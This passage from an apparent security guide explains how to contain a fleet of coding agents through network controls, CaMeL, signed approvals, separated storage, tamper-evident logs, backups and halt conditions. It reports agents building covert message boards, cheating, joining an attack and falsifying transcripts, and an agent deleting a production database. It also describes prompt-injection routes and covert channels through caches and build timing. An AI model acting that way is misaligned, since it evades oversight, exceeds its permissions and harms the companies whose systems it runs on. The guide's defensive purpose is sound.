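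OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a useful standard. After the July incident, the company added network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. A builder can check a design against this standard by assuming, for each machine in turn, that an agent controls it, and working out what the agent could then reach. An agent that takes over the package proxy in the example could reach the whole internet, unless a firewall on another machine, under another administrator's account, limits the proxy to the libraries' official source.

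OpenAI reports that meeting the standard came at great cost and delayed its research. On 18 August 2026, a significant number of workloads for its Astra model were still on hold until they met the new requirements. The company has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services. In its post, OpenAI explains what the controls should achieve but gives no test results.

The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. It considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust choice for especially risky work. The 20 agents could come close to this because the company knows which libraries they need, but an agent that has to research an unfamiliar problem could not.

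Some unwanted traffic may get out anyway. The NCSC encourages organisations to make agents' activity easy to attribute, for instance by sending traffic from addresses that outsiders can trace to the organisation. Anyone who receives unexpected requests then knows whom to contact.

### The model service

An agent with no internet access may still send large amounts of private data out of the company. In every round, the harness sends the model its instructions, notes and recent tool output. If a provider hosts the model, the company's source code goes to that provider in the normal course of work. The company can use a contract, but not a network rule, to govern what the provider does with the data.

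Only the harness should be able to use the connection to the model service. If the sandbox holds a key to that service, code running there can call the model directly and start helpers that never appear in the harness's log. The NCSC advises separating execution, infrastructure and model, which helps prevent this and makes it easier to cut off the model when someone has to stop an agent.

Provider-run tools can create another indirect path. Some providers offer web search or code execution on their own computers, where the company's firewall has no effect, so a sandboxed agent can still reach the web if its harness has web search switched on. The builder should turn off such tools in the harness and, where possible, in the account's settings.

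Hosting the model locally removes the provider from the path, but it requires expensive hardware and may mean using a weaker model. A provider under contract is probably acceptable for the 20 agents, since the company mainly fears an outsider steering the agents.

### Three capabilities that should not meet

Some combinations of permitted paths are more dangerous than any path alone. Under the three-capability rule, no agent may have all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and outside communication. The Frontier Model Forum describes the rule as a proposed precaution for higher-risk uses while research on prompt injection matures. In the Forum's example of an email assistant, removing one capability could mean letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, read less of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients.

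The 20 agents have all three. They read private source code, they read documentation that strangers wrote, and their requests to the package proxy reach the internet. They need the code and the documentation to do their job, so the company has to remove the outside communication. It can do that by replacing internet access with nightly copies of the libraries and a saved copy of the documentation.

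The rule is harder to apply over time. An agent that reads a hostile page on Friday may keep its text in notes until Sunday, when somebody gives the agent a network connection for an unrelated reason. Its settings did not show all three capabilities on either day. The company should therefore treat an agent that has read untrusted content as exposed for the rest of the run, and for as long as its notes survive.

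The capabilities are also matters of degree. An agent restricted to a list of approved recipients can still send private data to the wrong recipient on that list. The rule is a quick test for dangerous designs, and a design that passes may still be unsafe.

### CaMeL

An agent that needs all three capabilities requires a different defence. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text determine its actions. It builds on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find the version of a library that its release notes recommend, enter it in a program's settings and run the tests.

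1. The privileged model receives the engineer's request and a description of the tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything untrusted has arrived.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the release notes and stores them under a name. The privileged model never reads them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a version number. It has no tools.
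4. The interpreter labels this value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

If the notes contain an instruction for agents to switch off the check on payment amounts, it cannot add a step to the plan, but it could still corrupt the version number and cause the agent to install an old release with a known flaw. In step 4, a policy could prevent this by refusing any version that the company has not approved, whatever text the quarantined model read.

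In separate tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but reports differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and injection attacks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Because a rival adapted CaMeL for this test, the results may understate its performance. Zero successes in 629 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, and the rate could be higher against attackers who study the defence and design attacks for it.

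Part of the disagreement comes from the policies in step 4. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking set. A favourable figure may therefore come from CaMeL with its policies off, when it protects the plan but not the data the plan handles. The drop in completed tasks may not be inherent in the approach. Garby and colleagues built an agent with enforcement always on, which completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

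CaMeL also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a desktop computer and counted the tokens (units of text) they processed on 17 tasks. With CaMeL, the agents read about 1.6 times as many tokens as without a defence and wrote about 35 times as many. Paid model calls for the whole test cost $5.40. Adding a redundancy check, which repeats work to catch manipulation, raised this to $11.57 or $18.37, depending on the check. These sums are small for 17 tasks but would add up over thousands of rounds.

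Other limits matter more for long jobs. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a requirement such as "close every ticket you open before you finish". Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks the whole plan before it runs and sends a failed plan back for repair, but it also rejects some safe plans. The plan also has to exist before the agent reads anything untrusted. This works for tasks with foreseeable steps but much less well for debugging, where the next step depends on what the last test printed. Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL's data tracking has not been formally proved sound, and they found ways for information to escape it.

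It is unclear whether anyone uses CaMeL in production. The measurements above come from research implementations tested on benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL as a novel design pattern from developers but does not name a product that uses it.

### Messages between agents

Suppose agents 3 and 7 are updating two programs that call each other. The company intended its agents to work alone, but these two have to agree on a library version, so the company lets them exchange notices through a relay, a small service that passes on only certain messages.

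The relay first has to establish who is sending. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend tying each agent's separate identity to its own keys or certificates. If all 20 agents shared one key, anyone who stole it could pose as any of them. The agencies also recommend mutual authentication, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity before exchanging anything.

Each message then needs its own protection. The guidance warns that attackers can alter, replay or forge messages between agents, and it recommends checks on integrity and freshness. A signature shows that nobody has changed the message since the sender signed it. A serial number and a timestamp let the relay reject replayed messages. The joint guidance refers readers to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a non-profit security group's list of risks, which covers these dangers under insecure inter-agent communication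 (ASI07).

The relay should accept only a fixed format. A version notice needs the sender, the program, the library and the version, and each field can have a list of valid values. If the format has a "comments" field for free text, an agent can send anything through it.

Delegation, in which one agent gives another some of its permissions, needs a time limit. If agent 3 lets a helper read one program for an hour, the permission should expire automatically and cover no more than agent 3 could read. The joint guidance recommends an expiry timer and a record of the whole chain of grants, so that an investigator can trace each permission to its origin. It would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

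*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests delegation limits enforced outside the model. In an AgentDojo test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simulated human approval for actions that needed it, the limits reduced task utility by 8.6 percentage points. The loss would probably be larger in an unattended weekend run, because a real approver, unlike the simulated one, would not always be available.

None of this shows that the content of a message is safe. If hostile text has taken control of agent 3, agent 3 will still sign its messages correctly, and agent 7 will receive an authentic request from a registered agent to switch off a test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies switched on. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the result summarised and sent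 the summary in a message to a third agent, which could send email. CaMeL treated the database text as untrusted in the first two agents, but the third agent treated the coordinator's whole message, including the planted text, as its user's instruction and emailed private data to an outside address.

No single agent in this test could both read the database and send email. The three-capability rule therefore has to apply both to each agent and to every group of agents that can pass text to each other.

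Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and argue formally that it is hard to avoid. When a system has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, protecting each agent individually does not in general protect the system. Their remedy divides each message in two. Trusted instructions go to the receiving agent's planning model, and untrusted values travel separately, with their labels, where that model cannot read them. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with divided messages. The last improvement is small, but the benchmark is a poor test of attacks aimed deliberately at the boundary. Dividing messages reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the most capable models.

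A message to any of the 20 agents can supply information but cannot grant permission. An engineer sets agent 7's task and limits, and the agent's harness stores them where no message can change them. A notice that agent 3 chose version 4.2 may influence which version agent 7 tests, but it cannot assign agent 7 to another repository, no matter who signed it.

### Approvals and other traffic with operators

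Sometimes the task has to grow, and a person then has to approve the change in a way that agents cannot imitate. A model that reads "the engineering lead has approved this" in a comment, a document or another agent's message cannot reliably tell whether it is true. An approval should therefore carry a signature and travel on its own path to the software that enforces the limit, and the model does not need to see it.

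Suppose agent 7 needs a library that is not among the 256. Its request goes to an approval service on a separate machine. The service shows the engineer the library's name, its version and a fingerprint that it has calculated from the file itself. The engineer approves with a key stored on their own device. The signed approval names agent 7 and the fingerprint, works once and expires after 30 minutes. The package proxy checks all of this before releasing the file, so it rejects a file that has been changed or an approval used by another agent.

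The joint guidance supports parts of this design. It recommends signatures on authorised commands, integrity checks on task definitions, and fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. Control SC-37 in SP 800-53 covers the use of a separate channel for sensitive deliveries.

What the engineer sees on the screen matters as much as the signature. If agent 7 writes the summary, it can describe a dangerous change as routine, either by mistake or because of injected text. OWASP lists such misplaced trust in an agent as ASI09. The service should take the details from the system that will carry out the action and label the agent's explanation as a claim. It should also limit the number of requests, because an engineer who receives 40 in an hour will probably stop reading them.

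Ordinary reports can stay on the issue tracker. These reports are still a path out of the sandbox if engineers follow links or run commands that agents suggest, because an engineer's computer usually has the access that the sandbox lacks. Using plain text without active links removes some of this risk, but engineers still need to be careful about what they open or run.

### Fixed rules or model-based filters

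Most of these controls are fixed rules. Security researchers disagree about how far to rely on model-based filters, such as classifiers, as well.

Garby and colleagues argue that inspecting content starts an arms race, because every detector invites a new evasion, and that it "guarantees nothing". A fixed rule based only on where data came from gives the same result however cleverly an attacker words the data, and an auditor can read the rule and work out what it will block.

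One argument for filters is that such rules can keep agents from doing useful work. If CaMeL really completes only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, few companies will keep it switched on. Filters are also easier to add to an existing agent, and they can examine what fixed rules ignore. For example, the network rule that permits agent 7 to comment on an issue also permits a comment containing a customer's bank details, which a filter might catch.

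A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary actions would raise about 259 false alarms over the 72-hour run, or between three and four an hour. These rates are illustrative and generous to the filter. If the run included the 26 serious attempts assumed earlier, and they were again independent, the filter would have about a 23% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁶).

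Detection also has to be fast. OpenAI describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing the system monitors. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, but the export in the Drift theft took less than four minutes. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement about the recent incidents that relying on detection alone after the fact "will not be enough".

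Official guidance covers both rule-based and machine-learning methods without favouring either. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a range of mechanisms, from rule-based filtering to specialised machine learning. The NCSC mentions both classifiers and deterministic provers, programs that use logic to determine whether an action meets a rule.

Fixed rules are the better choice wherever the company can describe the forbidden action without judging what a text means. A rule can forbid connections from a sandbox to the internet, for example, but enforcing a ban on misleading comments requires judging what they mean. Filters are worth adding where such judgment is needed, provided that they can only refuse. If a filter can also grant permission, each mistaken approval opens a path. When a filter that can only refuse misses something, the company is no worse protected than it would be without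 the filter.

### The paths of the 20 agents

With the controls in place, the company can write down every path and what would show that its control has failed:

| Path | Permitted | Refused | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to package proxy | Downloads of approved libraries from the nightly copy | Other libraries, and all uploads | The proxy connects to the internet outside the nightly download |
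| Sandbox to code server | Reading assigned programs, writing to own branches | Other agents' branches, merging | An agent's identity appears on a branch that is not its own |
| Sandbox to the internet | Nothing | Everything, including name lookups | The firewall records one completed connection |
| Build server to other systems | Code server and package proxy | The internet, publishing | A new package version appears without an approval |
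| Agent to agent | Version notices through the relay | Free text, files, new tasks | An agent works on something that no engineer assigned |
| Harness to model service | Calls with the harness's key | Calls from sandboxes, provider-run tools | The provider bills for more calls than the harness recorded |
| Agent to engineers | Plain-text comments, approval requests | Email, active links | A comment reaches someone outside the company |
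| Engineers to agents | Signed tasks and approvals | Approvals in ordinary text | An action has no matching approval |

Most of these signs come from comparing two records on different machines, such as the provider's bill and the harness's log. An agent that has taken over one machine can falsify only the record on that machine. The company should also monitor refused connections. If a sandbox normally has two an hour and suddenly has 90, the cause may be a badly written test script or an agent looking for a way out. Someone should find out which it is before an agent can find a route that the table missed.

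The build cache is a shared store, so it needs its own separation. The table also leaves open the covert channel through the build server. An agent that can start a build every ten minutes and signal one bit by making it fast or slow can send 432 bits in 72 hours. That is enough for a secret key but far too little for the source code. The company can reasonably accept this channel as long as only the other agents can observe the build times and none of them has a path outside. If a public status page shows the length of the build queue, the company should take the page down before Friday.

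## Separating workspaces, memory, logs and backups

Even when a company controls every network path, its agents can exchange information through any storage that one can write to and another can read. Some of this storage is easy to overlook, such as a list of failed jobs or the names already taken in a directory.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least common mechanism applies here. Designers who follow it minimize the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. Any shared mechanism may carry information between its users, and making it safe enough for all of them is harder than making it safe enough for one. These designers therefore prefer to give each user a separate copy of a service rather than have all users share one.

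Control SC-4 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires organisations to prevent unauthorised and unintended transfers of information through shared system resources. It mainly concerns data that one user leaves behind in memory or on disk, which the next user should not be able to find. A company that reads SC-4 narrowly could wipe every disk between tasks and still let two agents exchange information through a cache they are both using.

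In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the shared store was an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents built their first message board there in May, using the ordinary credential the company had given them to install packages. They did not need to exploit any vulnerability. In early July, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new work, restricted requests and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. On 8 July, agents started another by putting messages in directory names. Greenblatt found that this took only the permissions needed to install a package. Agents could see each other's downloads in the service's cache before any of them tried to communicate.

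Reading from a store can also change it. When a cache fetches a package at someone's request, it adds an entry, and everyone who can see the entry can tell that the package was requested. For each store, the builder should find out what changes when an agent only reads from it.

### Five ways to divide a store

| Design | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate namespace | Each agent has its own area and cannot see into any other | Agents repeat each other's work |
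| Read-only copy | A separate process fills the store, and agents only read it | A mistake by that process reaches every agent |
| One-way drop box | Agents can add items but cannot read or list them | Whoever collects the items receives untrusted text |
| Append-only record | Writers can add entries but cannot change or delete them | Readers still receive whatever writers add |
| Deletion after each task | The harness destroys the storage when the task ends | Agents that run at the same time can still share it |

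AWS recommends separate namespaces for sessions, users, agents and tenants (customers sharing one system). Software outside the agents has to enforce these boundaries. If 20 agents log in with the same credential and only their prompts restrict them to their own folders, each agent can still access the others' folders.

A drop box can leak information through its replies. If an agent chooses its own file names and gets an error when a name already exists, it can find out what others have left there. The process that collects the files should assign the names and give every writer the same reply.

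Nobody can erase a poisoned entry from an append-only record, so someone has to add a second entry that withdraws it, and readers have to check for withdrawals. Deleting data after each task destroys evidence, so the harness should first copy anything an investigator might need. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took its compromised package service offline on 5 July.

The company can use a different design for each store. For the 20 agents, the permissions might look like this:

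| Store | Who can read | Who can write | Who can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Its agent, and reviewers through a copy | Its agent | The harness, when the task ends |
| Private notes | Its agent | Its agent, through the harness | The harness, on expiry |
| Shared findings | All agents | A publishing process | An engineer |
| Nightly copy of libraries | All agents | The import process | The import process |
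| Task queue | Each agent, for its own tasks | Engineers | Engineers |
| Credentials | The proxies that use them | The platform administrator | The platform administrator |
| Logs | Security staff and monitoring systems | Harness, proxies and host machines, by adding only | Nobody, until a fixed period ends |
| Backups | The restore process | The backup service | Two people together, after a delay |

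### Rebuilding the caches

The 20 agents use two caches, the package proxy's nightly copy of 256 libraries and the build cache of ready-compiled parts. The nightly copy is nearly safe, because a request no longer triggers a download from the internet. But the proxy must also hide anything a request changes, such as download counts and "last used" dates. Otherwise agent 3 could send agent 7 a message by downloading a chosen set of libraries, since agent 7 could see which ones were downloaded. With 256 libraries, each either downloaded or not, the message can carry 256 bits, enough for a secret key.

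The build cache needs more work, since every agent can write compiled parts that the other 19 load into their own programs. Many build tools file each part under a fingerprint of the source code it came from. This fingerprint identifies the source code but does not prove that the compiled part is correct, so an agent with write access could store a faulty part under the fingerprint of good code.

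The company can replace the build cache with two layers.

1. Each night, a clean machine compiles the approved libraries and the code that engineers have already merged. It publishes the parts as a shared base that agents can only read. Unmerged code from agents never runs on this machine.
2. Each agent also gets a private cache. The build server fills it with parts from that agent's builds, in a separate environment for each agent, and uses it for no one else.
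3. A build looks for each part in the base, then in the private cache. If neither has it, the build server compiles it.
4. The harness deletes the private caches when the run ends.

No agent can now write what another reads, so the build cache no longer connects any of the 190 pairs.

Private caches with a shared base add a modest amount of compile time if most parts come from common libraries. Suppose each agent's first build needs 1,000 parts, and each part takes two seconds to compile. With 20 empty private caches and no base, the first builds would take about 11 hours on the build server. If the base already holds 950 of the parts, they take about 33 minutes in total, plus 32 minutes a night to compile the base. The agents lose only the chance to reuse each other's new parts.

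Agents can still influence the base through changes that engineers merge, so a bad change that passes review reaches every agent the following night. Each private cache also needs a fixed share of the disk. If the caches draw on one pool, an agent that fills it will slow down the others, and they can detect the slowdown. The clearest sign that the separation has failed is a part in agent 7's build that came from agent 3's code.

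### Working directories, task queues and credentials

Each working directory should belong to one agent and one task. When several agents edit the same folder, they can overwrite each other's files, and a malicious file can remain there until another agent opens it. A sub-agent should get a copy of the files it needs and return its changes to the parent agent as a proposal. The directory should never contain tests or reference answers that a verifier will use later.

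A task queue is a list of jobs waiting for an agent, so anyone who can write to it can give agents orders. If agent 3 can add a job that agent 7 will pick up, it can give agent 7 instructions even if the relay between them blocks free text. Only engineers should add jobs, and each agent should see only its own. Engineers can limit an agent's replies to a short list, such as "started", "finished" and "blocked". An agent that finds more work can leave a proposal in a drop box for the engineers.

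Credentials need the strictest separation, because anyone who can read a shared store can use the secrets in it. The proxies described earlier insert credentials outside the sandbox, so the agents' own storage doesn't need to contain any. People still leave keys in configuration files, so the company should search the working copies for them before a run. If an agent has to hold a credential, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend one that expires when the job is complete. The credential should belong to that agent alone.

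### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile text in an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later work. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as a key attack vector and describes it as subtle manipulation over time that is hard to detect. An agent's own mistake can have the same effect, as with the note about program 9 in the first example.

Suppose that on Friday agent 3 reads the documentation page with the planted instruction and saves the note "Version 4.2 requires the payment check to be off" without recording the source. On Sunday the harness starts a new session and loads the note next to the company's instructions, where an outsider's claim looks like something the agent established itself.

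If the harness includes the note in every round, the note can influence 4,320 of agent 3's actions a day, or 86,400 actions a day across all 20 agents if they share a memory.

The July incident gives some idea of how readily agents act on text from a shared store. In its summary, OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on another company's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Greenblatt found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack. That proportion cannot be generalised to ordinary work, because the agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

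The incident was not a controlled test of memory poisoning. The Forum gives no success rates for such attacks and says that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks. A builder should assume that some poisoned notes will work, and limit how much of the system each one can affect and for how long.

A **provenance label** records where a piece of text came from. The harness has to write it, since a hijacked agent could mark its own notes as trusted. For each note, the harness records which agent wrote it, when, and everything that agent had read, then gives the note the trust level of its least trusted source. The harness puts notes with a low trust level into the prompt as quoted material, separate from the instructions, and no note can change the agent's permissions. The Forum describes techniques that alter untrusted text so that its origin is obvious to the model. These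 techniques make the model less likely to confuse the text with instructions but do not rule this out.

Once an agent has read one public web page, its context contains untrusted text, so every later note is labelled with the lowest trust level and the labels stop being useful. The harness can avoid this by producing each note in a separate model call that sees only one source, such as the output of one test, so the note's label depends only on that source.

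AWS also recommends integrity checks on stored state. These show whether anyone has altered a note since the harness saved it, but not whether the note was true when it was saved.

If a note expires after 12 hours, it can influence at most 2,160 of an agent's actions, compared with 12,960 over the whole run. The expiry period should depend on how easily the agent can check the fact again. A note that a test is unreliable can expire within hours, because the test is easy to run again. A copy of a note should keep the original expiry date unless the agent supplies new evidence, so that the agent cannot extend the note by copying it.

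**Rollback.** ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend versioning and rollback so that an operator can return a system to known-good behaviour. Suppose the harness saves a snapshot of each agent's notes every six hours. At 14:00 on Sunday, an engineer discovers that a note from 09:00 on Saturday is false. Restoring the snapshot from 06:00 on Saturday discards 32 hours of notes. If the labels also record which notes came from which, the engineer can instead delete the false note and any notes derived from it, and keep the rest. Either way, somebody has to review the roughly 5,220 actions the agent has taken since the false note appeared. Slow poisoning may have corrupted every snapshot, so the company should also keep the set of notes it approved before the run.

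A rollback removes bad text but doesn't close the route it came through. Three days after OpenAI took an agent message board offline, agents had set up a new one on the company's rebuilt package service. Those agents ran on a model that had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and erasing a store does not remove what a model learned from it.

### Sharing what the agents learn

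Complete separation wastes a lot of work. Suppose each of the 20 agents needs 40 minutes to find out that the new library has renamed a function. If the first to find out could tell the others, the group would save nearly 13 agent-hours. Thirty such discoveries would save 380 of the run's 1,440 agent-hours. Shared notes also help agents coordinate, since they can see which approaches have already failed.

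The July incident supports this argument. OpenAI thinks the message board made the agents far more capable than any of them would have been alone. Greenblatt found that they reached milestones together that they could not have reached separately, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself, and it trains its models to use a collaboration tool on joint tasks. It also found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left itself a note in an outside system and others came across it. Giving each agent a place for private notes might remove one reason to leave them in outside systems.

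A middle course is to keep working notes private and share only findings that have passed a review:

1. An agent submits a finding to a drop box in a fixed format, with the library, the version, the change and a test that demonstrates it.
2. A program runs the test in a clean sandbox.
3. An engineer decides on findings that no test can settle.
4. A publishing process adds accepted findings to a list that agents can only read, with a source and an expiry date for each.

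If every agent submits two findings a day, the company receives 120 in 72 hours. An engineer would need six hours to review them all at three minutes each. If the program can settle 100 of them, the engineer needs one hour for the rest. A second model could sort the queue but should not publish anything, because text that misled the first agent may also mislead the second.

Like the relay's format, this one should allow facts about the software ("the function is now called X") but not instructions ("agents can skip the payment test"). The review also reduces the saving, because several agents may make the same discovery while the first report is waiting.

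### Logs that an agent cannot edit

Investigators depend on logs to learn what an agent did, and an agent that can edit them can hide a mistake or an attack. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a company that lets an update agent write across the whole file system. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

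Other systems therefore have to write the agent's log. The harness can record each tool call, the proxies can record each request, and the machine that hosts the sandbox can record each command that actually ran. A company with only one record has nothing to compare it with. Greenblatt found that agents in the July incident had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale, for instance by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records.

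Each of these systems should send its log entries immediately to a log server under a separate account, where it has permission only to add entries. If every entry includes a serial number and a fingerprint of the entry before it, a deletion leaves a visible break in the chain. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate the whole chain to hide a deletion, so the company should save the latest fingerprint on another system every hour.

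Agents should not be able to read each other's logs. An agent's commands and file names appear in its log, so a log that other agents can read would work as another message board. Engineers and monitoring models do have to read logs, and they should treat agent-written text in them as untrusted too.

Storage is rarely a good reason to log less. At 4 kilobytes per action, the group's 259,200 actions need about one gigabyte. Saving everything the harness sends to the model in each round might take 100 gigabytes, but most of that is repetition, and the harness can save just the new part. Collecting and watching the logs takes more effort, and in August 2026 OpenAI was still improving its ability to do both.

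### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. PocketOS, Jer Crane's company, makes software for car rental businesses. Crane and Railway, which hosted the database, both published accounts. Each had a reputation to protect, but their accounts agree on most of the facts.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account in PC Gamer, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when a credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

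*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. The agent had found a Railway token on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, which deleted volumes immediately.

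Crane says that the same call deleted all the volume's backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. Abdelwahab instead says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway keeps disaster copies at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway recovered the data, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy it used. If it was a disaster copy, PocketOS's data was restored from a backup that its own token could not access.

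Railway's staff already knew how the API behaved. After a customer lost a volume on 13 April and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that API deletion was immediate and permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had separated staging from production, but the token gave access to both. If Railway had delayed deletions made through the API, someone could have restored the volume within minutes of noticing. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced this change on 1 May, and the company now delays the deletion of backups as well. A backup under another account would have limited the loss to whatever changed after the last copy, though it would not have prevented the outage. With hourly copies, PocketOS would have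 lost at most about an hour of bookings.

Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", which is good advice for any store. Railway also has a newer interface for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits what an agent can do, but Abdelwahab goes too far in the same post by concluding that an agent using the interface cannot go rogue. If one of the tools can delete a volume, the agent can still choose the wrong volume.

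### Backups beyond the agents' credentials

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Railway's documentation recommends three kinds of backup for a production database. Volume snapshots restore to the same project. A continuous record of changes lets the owner restore the database to any moment within a set period. The owner can also keep exported copies anywhere, including with another provider, where a token for the Railway account gives no access.

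Keeping a copy in a different place under the same account may not be enough. In a support thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, one user points out that deleting a Railway project also deletes any storage bucket inside it. Someone replying on Railway's behalf promises to separate backups from volumes, so that deleting one no longer deletes the other.

The joint guidance recommends reversibility and rollback but gives no specific advice on backups. SP 800-53's backup control, CP-9, has enhancements for storing critical copies in a separate facility and for requiring two people to approve a deletion.

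For the 20 agents, the company could arrange its backups as follows:

1. The backup service runs under its own account, with a different administrator. No agent, proxy or build server has a credential for it.
2. The service fetches copies from the code server, the package registry and the issue tracker every hour. Those systems cannot log in to the backup store.
3. The store refuses to change or delete any copy for 30 days. After that, deletion takes two people.
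4. Once a month, an engineer restores a copy to an empty machine and records how long it takes.

In step 2, the service needs permission to read everything it copies. This makes the backup store a valuable target for theft, so the company should encrypt the copies and keep the key elsewhere. If a system can only send its copies out, its credential should let it create new files in the store but not overwrite or delete old ones.

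The 30 days for which step 3 keeps backups must be longer than damage can go unnoticed. Suppose agent 7 deletes old release files at 20:00 on Friday, and an engineer notices at 09:00 on Monday, 61 hours later. A 48-hour undo window closed on Sunday evening. If the company kept its hourly backups for only 48 hours, the oldest would date from 09:00 on Saturday, 13 hours after the deletion. With 30 days of backups, the engineer can still restore the last one made before the deletion.

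A backup also preserves any harmful data present when it was made, such as a poisoned note or a token that the company has since withdrawn. The engineer should restore the backup to a machine with no network access and remove anything harmful before reconnecting the machine to the agents.

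## Deciding what stops the agent and who can stop it

Restoring a backup does little good while the agents that caused the damage are still running. Before the 20 agents start, the company has to set halt conditions, which are stated events or limits at which an agent's work must stop, and decide who may order a stop. It also has to build a way to stop an agent that ignores the order.

In the example, a small program called the supervisor watches for most of these events. It counts actions from the proxies' records, receives alarms and can cut agents off. It runs on its own machine under its own administrator account, and no agent has a credential for it.

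### Setting the halt conditions

| Halt condition | Setting for the 20 agents | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | The agent submits its last program for checking | Harness |
| Limit reached | 1,000 actions per program, 72 hours, or the budget for model calls | Supervisor, and a spending cap at the model provider |
| No progress | No further test passes for 90 minutes | Build server |
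| Task found impossible | The agent reports "blocked" and gives a reason | Harness |
| Forbidden action attempted | One attempt to reach logs, credentials or the supervisor, or 20 refused connections in an hour | Proxies and firewall |
| Monitor alarm | Any alarm that staff cannot clear in time | Monitoring system |
| Lost contact | Ten minutes without a renewal from the supervisor | Proxies |
| Human order | Any engineer on call gives it | Supervisor |

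An agent should lose its write access as soon as it reports that it has finished. A verifier decides later whether the work is good enough. Some agents never report that they have finished. OpenAI found that in many cases its agents kept attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 days after they had found the correct answer to their test. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had solved the task.

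A limit on effort covers such agents. OpenAI says the incident came mainly from agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. A company can base its limit on a trial. If the trial programs take 300 actions on average and the slowest takes 700, a limit of 1,000 leaves room for hard cases. Sub-agents should share their parent's limit, because otherwise an agent could quadruple it by starting three sub-agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks.

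To detect a lack of progress, the company needs a measure that the agent cannot raise by cheating. The number of passing tests on a list that engineers set before the run is better than the share of tests that pass, which an agent can raise by deleting failing tests. If that number does not rise for 90 minutes, or 270 actions at one every 20 seconds, the harness can set the program aside for an engineer and give the agent its next one.

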